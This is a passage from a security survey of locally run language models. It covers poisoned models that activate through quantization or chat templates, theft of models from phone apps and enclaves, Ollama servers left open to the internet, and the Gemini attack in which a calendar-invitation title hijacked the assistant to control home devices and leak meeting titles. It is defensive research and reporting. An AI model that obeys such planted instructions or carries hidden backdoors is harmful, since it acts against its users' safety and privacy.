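The simplest precaution against accidental damage is to use 8 bits where memory allows. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the refusal rate significantly. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) also recommends 8-bit GPTQ for most medical uses but calls for separate testing at 4 bits. Weights stored at 8 bits take about twice as much memory as at 4 bits. Using 8 bits does not protect against an attacker, however, since the poisoned StarCoder model produced its least secure code at that precision.

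Otherwise, someone has to test the exact file that will run. Standard quality checks can't replace that test. Kaya's half-sized error barely changed how well Llama predicted ordinary text, but it cut compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points. Kadadekar proposes a less demanding first check of whether a model's refusals still begin with their usual phrases. The check flagged all ten of the worst files for full testing and cleared 23 of the other 35, but Kadadekar had tuned it on the same files.

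Testing works much less well against an attacker, because the tester does not know what behaviour the attacker has hidden. A refusal test would not reveal that a model writes insecure code or recommends a particular restaurant. If the behaviour also needs a trigger, such as a certain phrase in the prompt, the tester would have to guess the trigger too.

A digital signature lets a device check that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. But quantization changes every weight, so the publisher's signature on the original cannot be used to verify a volunteer's compressed copy. The volunteer can sign the copy and list the original's fingerprint, the conversion software and the settings. If the software gives the same output every time, anyone can then repeat the conversion and compare the results. This would expose a volunteer who tampered with the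 weights, but not a publisher who poisoned the original, because an honest repeat of the conversion produces the same poisoned file.

A signature also has to cover more than the weights. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a backdoor in the chat template, the text pattern that software wraps around a user's message before the model reads it. An attacker can plant this backdoor without training the model.

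Some researchers try to make the conversion itself safer. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) shields the weights that matter most for safety, and Huang and colleagues suggest keeping such weights at 16 bits. Identifying those weights is difficult. Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety had more rounding error than others, but this did not predict which files became dangerous. In Kaya's tests, a general-purpose mix of 4 and 6 bits did not help Qwen2.5-3B, though that mix was not designed for safety.

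A simple defence against deliberate attacks is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them, which moves some of them out of the intervals the attacker chose. If noise moves A from 0.23 to 0.26, for example, the file stores 11 instead of 10. On a poisoned version of Phi-2 quantized to 8 bits, Egashira and colleagues found that the right amount of noise raised the share of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5%. A tenth of that amount raised it only to 32.6%, and ten times as much ruined the model's coding ability. The right amount differs between models, and a user who doesn't know what the attack does can't easily tell whether they have added enough.

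A newer attack defeats this defence by planting a few very large weights. The largest weight sets the scale for its block, so the others round to zero. If S were 1 instead of 0.1, both A and B would become zero, even with a small amount of noise. In tests by Seo and colleagues, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 59% with noise. QuantGuard, a defence that adjusts how each weight rounds, did not help.

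Seo and colleagues' own method, ReQOR, cut the attack's success rate to 0.3%. It feeds the same input to the original and compressed versions of each layer, finds where the outputs differ most, and adds a correction that restores the original's output there. The full correction raised average memory use from 2.8 to 4.9 GiB. A smaller one added only about 0.1 GiB but left the attack succeeding 7% of the time. They did not test ReQOR against attackers who know about it and design around it. ReQOR needs the full-precision weights to calculate the correction, so a user with only the compressed file must rely on someone else to do it.

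## Protected areas on the phone: guarding model weights and personal data

Publishers of open models let anyone copy the weights. Others adapt a model privately and ship it inside a phone app, and they treat the phone's owner as a possible thief because they want people to use the model without being able to copy it. The owner's concern is personal data. An assistant that draws on mail, messages and calendar entries gathers them in one place, where an attacker who takes over the operating system could read them all. According to *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the Linux kernel, on which Android runs, has about 40 million lines of code and 9,756 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Engineers have proposed enclaves on the phone to guard against both dangers, but an enclave built for the publisher differs from one built for the owner.

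### How people copy a model out of an app

An attacker can steal a model by installing the app on their own phone and taking the app apart at leisure, without breaking into anyone else's phone. According to *SoK*, a July 2026 survey of AI on phones by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (unrelated to the survey of agent attacks with the same short title), such attacks are comparatively practical for this reason.

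The simplest way to extract a model is to unpack the app and look for the model file. These files usually have recognizable endings, such as .tflite for Google's LiteRT and .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML, so a program can search for them. Some developers compile the model into program code, which leaves no separate file to find, but a research tool called REDLC can rebuild a working model from one kind of compiled code.

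Encryption protects against a search for model files, but the phone has to decrypt the model before running it. ModelXtractor, another research tool, finds the decrypted model in a running app's memory and copies it. AdvDroid intercepts the code that loads the model. Researchers have also worked out a model's architecture, though not its weights, by measuring the phone's power use.

With most apps, an attacker doesn't need to go that far. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which most mobile apps left their models completely unprotected and the rest only encrypted the files. More recent, indirect evidence comes from THEMIS, a tool that hides an ownership mark in a model so that its publisher can recognize stolen copies. To add the mark, THEMIS has to reach the model in a finished app and change some of its weights. According to the mobile *SoK*, it managed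 this in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. It failed on the rest because they resisted repackaging or used a decryption method it did not support. A thief could presumably copy the models that THEMIS was able to change.

Other defences are designed to make a stolen model useless. MMGuard ties the model to its app so that it gives wrong answers anywhere else, which adds about 449 milliseconds to the app's start-up time. DynaMO scrambles the weights so that the changes cancel out only when the model runs, which cut the share of them that researchers could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%. Both defences run in ordinary memory on a phone the attacker controls, so the attacker can alter the check on the app or watch the model's calculations.

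### Running the whole model inside TrustZone

TrustZone, a feature of the Arm processors in most phones, divides the phone into a normal world, which runs Android and the apps, and a secure world with its own small operating system. The hardware stops the normal world from reading the secure world's memory. Phone makers use the secure world for jobs such as storing keys and playing copy-protected video. These jobs need far less memory than a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights, which takes up 8 GB.

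TZ-LLM runs a language model entirely in TrustZone's secure world to protect it from a curious phone owner or an app that has taken over Android. The first difficulty is memory. Permanently reserving 8 GB leaves too little for other apps. If the phone claims the memory only when someone asks the model a question, it usually has to move other apps' data first, because TrustZone can protect only eight regions and each must be contiguous in physical memory.

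On the test board that Wang, Shi and colleagues used, a straightforward version took 11.6 seconds to prepare Llama 3 8B. Moving other data took up to 4.2 seconds of that and decrypting the weights took 0.9. Most of the rest went on starting the software and reading the file from storage. Processing a 512-token prompt then took 164 seconds, because the secure world could not use the NPU (neural processing unit), the chip that speeds up AI arithmetic.

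TZ-LLM hides much of the preparation time by overlapping it with computation. A model always uses its layers in the same order, so the phone can load weights before it needs them. Suppose a model has four layers, and each takes one second to load and one second to compute. Doing these steps one at a time takes eight seconds. If the phone loads each layer while computing the previous one, it finishes in five. Afterwards, the phone frees the last layers first, so the secure world keeps one unbroken stretch of memory containing the layers that the next prompt needs first. With layer 1 already loaded, the next prompt takes four seconds.

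The other difficulty is that Android also needs the NPU, for tasks such as retouching photos, so the two worlds have to share it. Moving the driver for the board's NPU and the system code it relies on into the secure world would add more than 60,000 lines to the trusted computing base. Handing the NPU from one complete driver to another would also take 32 milliseconds each time. TZ-LLM instead puts about 1,000 lines in the secure world, enough to start a job and detect when it has finished, while Android's driver still schedules the jobs. When the model's turn comes, the secure world locks Android out of the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to end, and only then lets the NPU read the model's memory. It also numbers the jobs so that a compromised Android can't repeat or reorder them.

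Across four models and three benchmarks, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer than an unprotected model to produce its first token, and generated later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. This comparison is a little generous to TZ-LLM because the unprotected model also had to load from storage. A phone with enough spare memory could keep the whole model loaded, and compared with that setup, TZ-LLM's overhead was 8.1% to 21.2% on two of the benchmarks but 2.5 to 3.7 times on everyday chat, where prompts are short and loading takes up most of the wait.

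FlexServe, from the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tries to avoid needing the unbroken stretch of memory. On a 16 GB board with 8 GB already in use, claiming another 8 GB in one piece took 6.44 seconds, against 0.56 seconds for an ordinary request. FlexServe therefore places a small monitor beneath Android that keeps a second map of the phone's memory, which Android cannot edit. To protect a page (a small block of memory), the monitor deletes it from this map. Android can no longer read the page but can still request it back when other apps run short of memory, and the secure world then selects which parts of the model to release.

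Wang, Shi and colleagues had considered such a map but rejected it because, in their tests, it slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and by up to 9.8%, and it did not stop other chips in the phone from reading memory directly. FlexServe's monitor addresses both problems by switching the protection on only while a secure model is active and by removing protected pages from the separate map that those other chips use. This design adds another piece of highly privileged software that everyone has to trust.

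In tests by Wu and colleagues, FlexServe produced its first token 10.05 times as fast as a simple TrustZone version, and 2.44 times as fast as one with overlapped loading and a secure NPU. Other apps kept 97.2% of their usual performance. These speedups are relative to slower protected designs, so they can't be compared directly with TZ-LLM's slowdown against an unprotected model.

Both teams ran their measurements on development boards rather than commercial phones, and both exclude physical attacks. This exclusion is awkward for TZ-LLM because TrustZone does not encrypt memory, and the attacker TZ-LLM is meant to stop often owns the phone and can open the case.

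### Disguised weights outside the enclave

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes running only part of the model in the enclave as the mainstream approach, because enclaves usually lack the memory and speed for all of it. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that running the whole model in the enclave took 112 times as long as running it unprotected, while its split version took 1.49 times as long. TZ-LLM avoids most of that slowdown by letting the secure world use the NPU temporarily, but it requires changes to both of the phone's operating systems.

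The split works because most of a model's arithmetic is multiplying numbers by large tables of weights. The enclave disguises each table and sends it to an ordinary graphics chip for the multiplication, then removes the effect of the disguise from the result. Only the recipe for the disguise, which is tiny, has to stay secret.

Two common ways to disguise a weight table are to shuffle its columns and to multiply each column by a secret number. In this example, the table has two columns of two weights each, and the publisher has trained a public base model a little further on private data, which changed the weights slightly.

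| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Public base model | (3, 4) | (4, −3) |
| Private model | (3.1, 3.9) | (4.1, −2.9) |
| Disguised table, outside the enclave | (2.05, −1.45) | (6.2, 7.8) |

The enclave doubled the first private column, halved the second and swapped them. If the input is (1, 1), the private model's correct results are 3.1 + 3.9 = 7.0 and 4.1 − 2.9 = 1.2. The graphics chip, working with the disguised table, returns 0.6 and 14. The enclave swaps these back, halves the 14 and doubles the 0.6, which gives 7.0 and 1.2. (Real systems disguise the input as well.)

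Each column can be drawn as an arrow on graph paper. Shuffling changes the order of the arrows and multiplying by a positive number changes their length, but neither changes their direction. The disguised column (6.2, 7.8) points 1.6 degrees away from the public column (3, 4) and 88 degrees away from the other public column, so an attacker can tell which one it came from. The public column has length 5 and the disguised one has length 9.96. Shrinking the disguised column to length 5 gives (3.11, 3.91), which is almost exactly the private column.

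Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, based an attack called ArrowMatch on this idea. They first measured how far private training turns the columns of real models. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle, a private column was on average 0.0006 from its own public original and 0.80 from the next closest column. A wrong match is therefore unlikely. The attack then corrects the remaining errors in length by training the copy on a small set of answers from the protected model, less than 1% of the original training data.

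The ArrowMatch attack was tested against five published methods of disguising model weights, on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights. Its copies were 1.67 times as accurate as a baseline copy, made without seeing any private weights by training the public model on the same kind of answers. Copies made from completely exposed weights were 1.70 times as accurate as the baseline, so the disguises had protected almost nothing.

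The attack needs a public model related to the private one. If a publisher trained its model from scratch and never released an earlier version, the attacker would have nothing to match it against. Few app developers can afford to train from scratch, so Wang, Dong and colleagues assume that their targets started from public models.

The paper's repair, ArrowCloak, adds a secret column to every column before shuffling. If the secret column is (5, −4), the private column (3.1, 3.9) becomes (8.1, −0.1), which points closer to the wrong public column than to the right one. For the input (1, 1), the graphics chip now returns 8.0. The enclave multiplies the same input by the secret column, gets 5 − 4 = 1, and subtracts it to recover 7.0. The enclave therefore multiplies by one extra column instead of a whole table. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch gained only about 10% over the yardstick. The paper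 also argues that undoing the disguise amounts to solving "learning with errors", a problem hard enough that cryptographers build encryption on it.

In September 2026, about a year after ArrowCloak appeared, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single attack, Collapse, breaks ArrowCloak, LoRO and three other schemes. The paper also showed that all five disguise weights with some combination of four operations: shuffling columns, scaling them, changing a few individual weights, and adding a pattern made from a few secret columns.

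The two-number example makes the last operation look stronger than it is. A column in BERT, one of the models they attacked, has 768 numbers, so it can vary in 768 independent directions. A pattern made from two secret columns disturbs two of them and leaves the other 766 intact.

An attacker still has to find out which directions the pattern disturbs. Enclaves change the disguise from time to time so that nobody can study one version for long, but the weights underneath stay the same, so an attacker can compare versions to find those directions. More frequent changes can therefore make the weights easier to steal. Collapse records several disguised versions of one table and works out which columns correspond. It then compares four of the versions to separate what changed from what did not, removes the secret pattern and matches the columns with the public model as before.

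Copies that Collapse made from ArrowCloak's disguised weights got 90.3% of answers right, averaged over ten combinations of model and task. Copies made from completely exposed weights averaged 91.1%, and copies made without the weights averaged 62.5%. The disguise therefore gave very little protection. All the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, so the results don't show how well a stolen model would hold a conversation.

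Zhou, Li and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that blends columns and also transforms the input. Against it, Collapse's copies fell to 62.2%, no better than having no weights at all. But they tested only the existing version of Collapse and do not claim that the disguise would survive an attack designed to break it. ArrowCloak also held up against the attack it was designed to stop. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues similarly conclude that no earlier scheme is both secure and efficient, before proposing another. Given this record, a publisher that cares about protecting its weights has good reason to keep the whole model inside the enclave, as TZ-LLM and FlexServe do.

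### A vault for the owner's data

AISeal, which Google announced on 7 October 2026, focuses first on protecting the phone owner's data. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, describe a vault for the personal data that an assistant uses, such as an index connecting someone's emails, messages and calendar. The vault is a protected virtual machine, a small, separate computer in software that runs beside Android. A hypervisor called pKVM runs beneath both and prevents Android from accessing the virtual machine's memory, so the data should stay private even if an attacker takes over Android completely.

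Several services share the vault, because running a separate virtual machine for each would use more memory and battery. Databases hold the personal data, models process it, and assistants use both. Access controls inside the vault determine what each service may use. If the owner asks for a summary of tomorrow's appointments, the assistant queries the calendar database and runs the model, all inside the vault. Outbound controls then let only the finished answer pass to Android.

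A compromised Android would still have access to that answer, since Android draws it on the screen, but not to the whole calendar. It might also pose as the user and send repeated questions, so the protection depends heavily on how the vault checks that a request is genuine. The vault also doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a malicious invitation enters it with the rest of the calendar.

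The databases can already use AppSearch, Android's search library, or a phone maker's own storage, but running models in the vault depends on "future integrations" with AICore, Android's service for local models. Until those arrive, the appointments presumably have to leave the vault for an AICore model to read them, which would expose them to the compromised system that the vault is supposed to keep out.

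Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, published a different design in April. AISeal puts several services in one vault, whereas AgenTEE gives each company's software a virtual machine of its own. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a newer processor feature that lets a phone create such machines, which Arm calls realms, whenever it has enough memory. An assistant might involve one company's agent (the program that plans the steps and calls other services), another company's model and a bank's app, and none of them wants the others to see its secrets. The parts come together as follows:

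1. The phone loads each company's starting software, which is public, into a separate realm.
2. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the company and proves by remote attestation that it is running that software.
3. The company then sends its secret material, such as the model's weights or the agent's instructions.
4. The realms check one another and exchange data through shared memory that Android cannot read.
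5. An ordinary Android app passes the user's request to the agent.

This added less than 5.15% to the running time, compared with running the same parts as ordinary programs. The figure is an estimate for hardware that is not yet on sale. Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype of CCA on an inexpensive development board, and they caution that the prototype cannot exactly predict how real CCA chips will perform.

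Abdollahi and colleagues also criticize the kind of virtual machine that AISeal uses, because its security rests on Android's hypervisor rather than on the hardware. Ang and Jiang call their vault "hardware-isolated". These descriptions differ less than they seem to, because the processor enforces the memory map with both pKVM and CCA. But with pKVM the hypervisor writes the map, so a bug in the hypervisor could expose the vault's contents. CCA gives that job to a smaller piece of firmware, which Abdollahi and colleagues put at about 27,000 lines of code, compared with 300,000 for a hypervisor. AISeal's advantage is that it can run on existing processors.

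### Whose interests each enclave serves

| System | What it protects | Against whom | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Model weights | The phone's owner; malicious apps; Android | Secure-world operating system; model software; small NPU driver |
| FlexServe | Model weights; prompts and answers, if the app that sends them is also in the secure world | A compromised Android kernel | Secure world; the monitor beneath Android |
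| AISeal | The owner's personal data | A compromised Android | The pKVM hypervisor; the access controls in the vault |
| AgenTEE | Weights, agent code and app secrets | Android on the user's phone; the other companies | CCA hardware and firmware |

Only AISeal puts the phone owner's data first, while TZ-LLM and AgenTEE mainly serve companies. Under TZ-LLM, the user's question begins in an ordinary app, where a compromised Android system can read it before it reaches the secure world. AgenTEE's trust model explicitly assumes that users trust their own phones but companies don't trust those phones. FlexServe aims to protect both companies and users, but Wu and colleagues concede that it cannot hide questions and answers that pass through an ordinary app.

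The interests of the model's developer and the phone's owner do overlap. The protection that stops the owner from copying a model also stops malware from altering it, which benefits the owner even if the weights are public. Abdollahi and colleagues add that keeping an agent's instructions secret protects its users, because attackers who know the instructions can write more effective prompt injections. This is a fair point for a banking assistant, although a design that depends on secret instructions for its safety is fragile.

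Despite these benefits, a protected area also prevents the device's owner from inspecting what it holds. Alexander Hanff found Chrome's model and Claude Desktop's registration files because he could read his own disk and his computer's logs. Auditors can also use the methods that thieves use to extract a model from an app. The mobile *SoK* describes TIM, a tool that rebuilds the models inside Android apps so that testers can probe them for errors. TIM could not do this if the phone never exposed the weights. An outsider could still query a protected model, but would probably miss any behaviour with a hidden trigger.

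Remote attestation does not fully make up for this. In AgenTEE, the measurement covers the public software that the realm starts with, and the company sends its private code and instructions afterwards. An owner could therefore confirm that the right starting software had loaded without knowing what the agent had been instructed to do. Because Android controls the phone's network hardware, the owner could cut the encrypted connection to the company, but could not see whether it carried a licence check or a copy of last week's messages.

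Owners could get better checks if a phone showed them the same attestation it gives the publisher, and if a public transparency log listed every version of the agent's code and the software that loads it. The weights could still stay secret. Outbound controls like AISeal's could also let a publisher's enclave return answers to the phone while blocking its direct access to the internet once the weights had arrived. AgenTEE could not block internet access for every realm, because some of its apps, such as one for booking travel, have to contact an outside service.

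## Home and office model servers left open to the internet

Someone who runs an openly published model on their own computer can inspect every file and keep their prompts away from cloud operators. Many people also want to use that model from a phone or weaker laptop, so they run it as a small server. The owner, rather than a cloud provider, is then responsible for deciding who may connect. Thousands of these servers accept requests from anyone on the internet.

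### Who can reach an Ollama server

Ollama, one of the most popular programs for running local models, answers prompts sent by other software, such as a code editor. According to its documentation, it listens by default on port 11434 at 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses to mean itself. With this setting, other machines can't connect to it.

Ollama doesn't require a login for these local requests, which can include prompts and commands to download, copy or delete models. With the default address, this means trusting every program on the same machine. That is reasonable on a laptop with one user, because malware in that user's account could read most of their files anyway, but less reasonable on a shared office computer, where one employee's program could delete a model that a colleague needs. Code from web pages also runs on the user's machine, in the browser, so browsers and Ollama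 both restrict which sites can use the local address.

To let in other devices, the owner changes a setting called OLLAMA_HOST. The value 0.0.0.0 makes Ollama listen on all of the machine's IPv4 addresses. As centron's *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026) warns, this opens the server to the network but doesn't add a login. How far the server is then open depends on what surrounds it:

| Arrangement | Who can send requests |
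|---|---|
| Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1 | Programs on the same machine |
| Ollama listens on 0.0.0.0 behind a typical home router | Every device on the home network, including a guest's phone |
| The same, but the router forwards the port | Anyone on the internet |
| Ollama listens on 0.0.0.0 on a rented server with a public address and no firewall | Anyone on the internet |
| Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, but a tunnel on the same machine passes on outside requests without a login | Anyone who finds the tunnel's address |

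The tunnel bypasses the default setting because the forwarding program runs on the owner's machine, so Ollama treats a stranger's request like one from a local program. In *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that Ollama's examples for such set-ups only forward requests, and that owners have to add the login themselves.

Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run, can also expose a server without its owner realizing. The command in Ollama's Docker instructions opens the port to other machines, and Docker routes the traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall. The server can therefore stay open even if the owner has blocked the port in ufw.

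### 175,108 hosts in 293 days

In January 2026, the security company SentinelOne published *Silent Brothers*, which reported on scans by its research team SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys. A scan of this kind contacts network addresses and recognizes an Ollama server by its reply. It can then query the server for its models and their capabilities. Over 293 days in 2025, the scans recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

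Far fewer hosts were open at any one time than the total suggests. The scans found 36% of the hosts exactly once, while about 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. A long scan inflates the total by adding hosts that are open only briefly. In a hypothetical case where 10,000 servers are always open and another 500 appear each day and vanish the next, a scan on any one day finds 10,500 servers, but the total after 293 days is 10,000 + 293 × 500 = 156,500. Home internet providers also sometimes change their customers' addresses, so one computer can count as several hosts.

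The data don't show clearly how many of the hosts were in people's homes. SentinelOne placed 56% on fixed-line telecom networks, and HackingPassion, a security blog, repeated this as the share on residential networks. But fixed lines also serve offices. When SentinelOne grouped the same hosts by type of infrastructure, telecom and residential networks had only 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. SentinelOne could not classify 16% or 19% of the hosts, depending on the method.

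More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which shows only that a model on the server can write tool calls. SentinelOne considers tool calling the most serious risk because a stranger might get the server to run code or open files. However, Ollama sends each call back to the program that made the request, and that program decides whether to carry it out. A stranger who asks an open server to delete a file would normally get back only the delete command. The danger is greater if the owner has also exposed an agent or a document search tool that acts on the model's output, but a list of models does not show whether this is the case.

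### Decoys and later counts

Some apparently open servers can be decoys that security researchers set up to record what attackers do. Censys counted 21,100 Ollama hosts on one day in September 2025 (*Ollama Drama*, 2025). Over half were in one Amazon network, where more than 70% of the hosts ran at least 49 services, far more than an ordinary server needs. Censys excluded every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. A decoy that imitates only Ollama would still pass this filter. SentinelOne does not describe a similar filter for its count of 175,108 hosts.

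Censys also sent two harmless questions to the models on the remaining hosts, and about 1,500 hosts (14%) answered at least one. Some of the others may have been too slow to answer in time. Still, a server that lists its models publicly will not necessarily run them for anyone who sends a prompt.

Three later counts came from LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026) and the security company Rapid7, whose results Cornelißen reports.

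| When | Who counted | Ollama hosts found |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, over 293 days | SentinelOne and Censys | 175,108 |
| September 2025, one day | Censys | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| February 2026 | LeakIX | 12,269 |
| 11 May 2026 | CyberDesserts, using two scanning services | 25,000 to 30,000 |
| 10 November 2026 | Rapid7 | 7,675 |

The drop from May to November does not prove that owners closed their servers, because scanning services recognize Ollama in different ways and CyberDesserts found that their totals differ substantially. Exposure of AI software in general has grown. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys found 44 such products at 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and at 267,915 in July 2026. The largest group was 113,926 hosts running n8n, which connects models to services such as email and databases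 and stores the passwords for them. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, first shipped with a control panel on 5 January 2026, and by 7 April Censys could see 85,478 of these panels. Some of the panels may require a password. An open n8n or OpenClaw installation puts more at risk than an open Ollama server because it can act on other systems directly.

### What strangers do with open servers

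Anyone who can reach an Ollama server can add to its list of models, so Rapid7 checked these lists for signs of misuse. It found entries apparently left by strangers on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%). Many were markers, some of which contained the server's own address. On 1,817 servers, a model had come from a bare network address. When a server downloads a model from an address that a stranger controls, the stranger learns that the server accepts commands and can connect to outside machines. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the owners of those servers had probably not checked their lists for months.

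These entries are evidence of intrusion but not of theft. On 55 servers, they contained paths to sensitive files such as password lists, but Rapid7 could not tell whether anyone had read the files. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 also warned that such counts should exclude likely decoys, which are designed to attract these traces.

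*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes what visitors tried on 14 decoy servers that imitated Ollama and two similar products. In four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests only checked what was on the server, for example by asking for the list of models. Only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to write something. Other visitors searched for passwords and cloud keys. CyberDesserts ran its own decoy for 72 hours in May, saw a similar pattern, and recorded no attacks aimed specifically at AI software.

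Many of the prompts that Lenhard's decoys received were tests. Visitors sent riddles with changing numbers, which a canned reply would get wrong, and asked the model for its true name. People who resell access would have good reason to run such tests. HackingPassion describes a marketplace that offers models from more than 30 providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, at 40% to 60% below the usual price. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so an open Ollama server can't run them locally. A reseller offering them would need stolen access to a paid account or would have to cheat the buyer. Rapid7 found 1,190 servers with models named after GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, but these were probably small models under false names.

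The simplest loss for an owner is computing time. SentinelOne points out that a spammer can write messages on someone else's machine while the owner pays for the electricity and no provider watches for abuse. The bill can be larger if the server also offers cloud models, which appear in Ollama's model list but run in the company's data centres. In Rapid7's scan, 79% of the servers listed at least one. If the owner has signed in, strangers may be able to use the account, although Rapid7 confirmed no such case and did not know how many servers were signed in.

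The heaviest documented losses involve stolen keys for cloud services. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports on victims who faced fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. An office that runs its own gateway to several cloud models keeps such keys on the gateway server. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) describe attackers who broke into gateways to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

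Some of Lenhard's visitors tried to replace the model. If they succeed, the owner's other devices are also at risk. For example, a programmer's laptop might send a coding task to the office server and carry out the tool calls that come back. The laptop trusts those replies because they come from the programmer's own server, so a stranger who controls the model could send it harmful commands.

### Closing the server, and who should do it

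An owner who uses the model on one machine can keep the default address. With Docker, the owner has to bind the port to 127.0.0.1 explicitly. Moving Ollama to an unusual port gives little protection, since Censys found over a quarter of Ollama hosts on ports other than 11434.

*Remote Ollama access via Tailscale or WireGuard, no public ports* recommends using a private network to reach the server from elsewhere. Each approved device holds a key and connects through an encrypted link, so the server needs no port open to the public. The alternative is a reverse proxy, a program that checks a password or key before passing each request to Ollama. The owner must also block direct access to Ollama's port, or a stranger can bypass the proxy.

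To check the result, Cornelißen suggests requesting the model list from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection. If the list contains an entry that nobody can explain, Rapid7 advises treating the whole server as compromised rather than just deleting the entry. Updating also matters because Ollama versions before 0.17.1 have a flaw that lets strangers read parts of the server's memory, which can hold the owner's private prompts.

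Outsiders have few ways to secure an exposed server on its owner's behalf. A cloud company can switch off a rented machine, but SentinelOne notes that no outside party has similar control over a computer in someone's home.

Ollama's maintainers leave it to each server's owner to add a login. According to LeakIX, users have been asking for a built-in one since October 2023. In September 2024, Ollama's founder turned down working code for a password check and recommended using a proxy instead. The founder later explained that people need many different kinds of login, so the team preferred to focus on serving models and let established proxy programs handle access. This arrangement is sensible for a company with a system administrator.

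LeakIX calls relying on owners to configure a proxy negligence, because hobbyists who follow a quick guide will not do so. It claims that "nobody does it" and cites the 12,269 open servers it counted as proof. That count excludes servers behind a working login, so it shows that the advice to use a proxy fails for thousands of people, but not what share of owners ignore it.

LeakIX also compares Ollama with the databases MongoDB and Redis, which once accepted outside connections by default. Attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases in January 2017. The comparison is a little unfair, since Ollama's default address is already safe. But Redis added a further protection in 2016, refusing outside connections unless the owner explicitly allows them. A similar rule in Ollama would stop many accidents with 0.0.0.0, but not those with tunnels, whose requests appear to come from the same machine.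 Requiring every program to present a key would cover both cases, but would mean some extra set-up for people who never share their model.

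## Calendar invitations that controlled a smart home

Google's Gemini assistant runs behind its user's Google login, so strangers can't connect to it as they can to an open Ollama server. But anyone who knows a Gmail address can send an invitation to the calendar that Gemini reads. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that an invitation was enough to turn on a boiler, open a window or start a video call on the victim's phone. They attacked only their own accounts but used the public versions of Gemini.

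### From the invitation to the boiler

Gemini used a central model, the orchestrator, to plan how to meet a request. The orchestrator gave each part of the job to a specialized agent, such as one for Google Calendar or one for Google Home, which controls household devices. The attack made four crossings:

1. Outsider to calendar: The attacker sent an invitation with an instruction to Gemini in its title. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Limiting it to known senders does not stop a colleague or a former friend.
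2. Calendar to model: Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent then fetched them, and the malicious title entered the conversation with the rest.
3. Model to tool call: Google had tried to guard this crossing. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent's working text stayed private. But the calendar agent's answer went back to the orchestrator with the title in it. The title told Gemini to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then to call the Google Home agent.
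4. Tool call to device: Google Home carried out the command as if the user had given it. In other versions, Gemini called an Android tool that opens links, which started Zoom or the web browser with whatever permissions those apps already had.

The platform did not check the model's decision before sending the command to the device. A user who says "thanks" is not asking to open a window, and ordinary software could have required the user's approval before passing on the command. Limiting the permitted values, such as a thermostat's temperature range, would not have helped, because opening a window is a valid command when the owner wants it.

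The link tool could also leak data. In one experiment, Gemini added the titles of six meetings to a web address and opened it, which sent the titles to the attacker's server. Even opening a plain link revealed the phone's network address and, from that, the user's approximate location.

### Fourteen scenarios and their ratings

Nassi and colleagues describe 14 scenarios in five classes:

- Short-term context poisoning changes what Gemini tells the user during one conversation.
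- Long-term memory poisoning plants a false note in the memory that Gemini keeps between conversations.
- Tool misuse makes an agent misuse its own tools, for example when the calendar agent deletes events.
- Automatic agent invocation starts a different agent, as in the boiler attack.
- Automatic app invocation starts another app on the phone, and works only on Android.

Some scenarios were not new experiments. For disinformation, the paper relies on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. It presents phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of attacks that the team did carry out.

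To rate the risks, Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage of each scenario and used the worst of the four as its impact. Likelihood was the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. Most of the attacks scored 3 for equipment (a laptop will do), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for prior knowledge (the victim's email address), 3 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction:

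(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". A table then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating.

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
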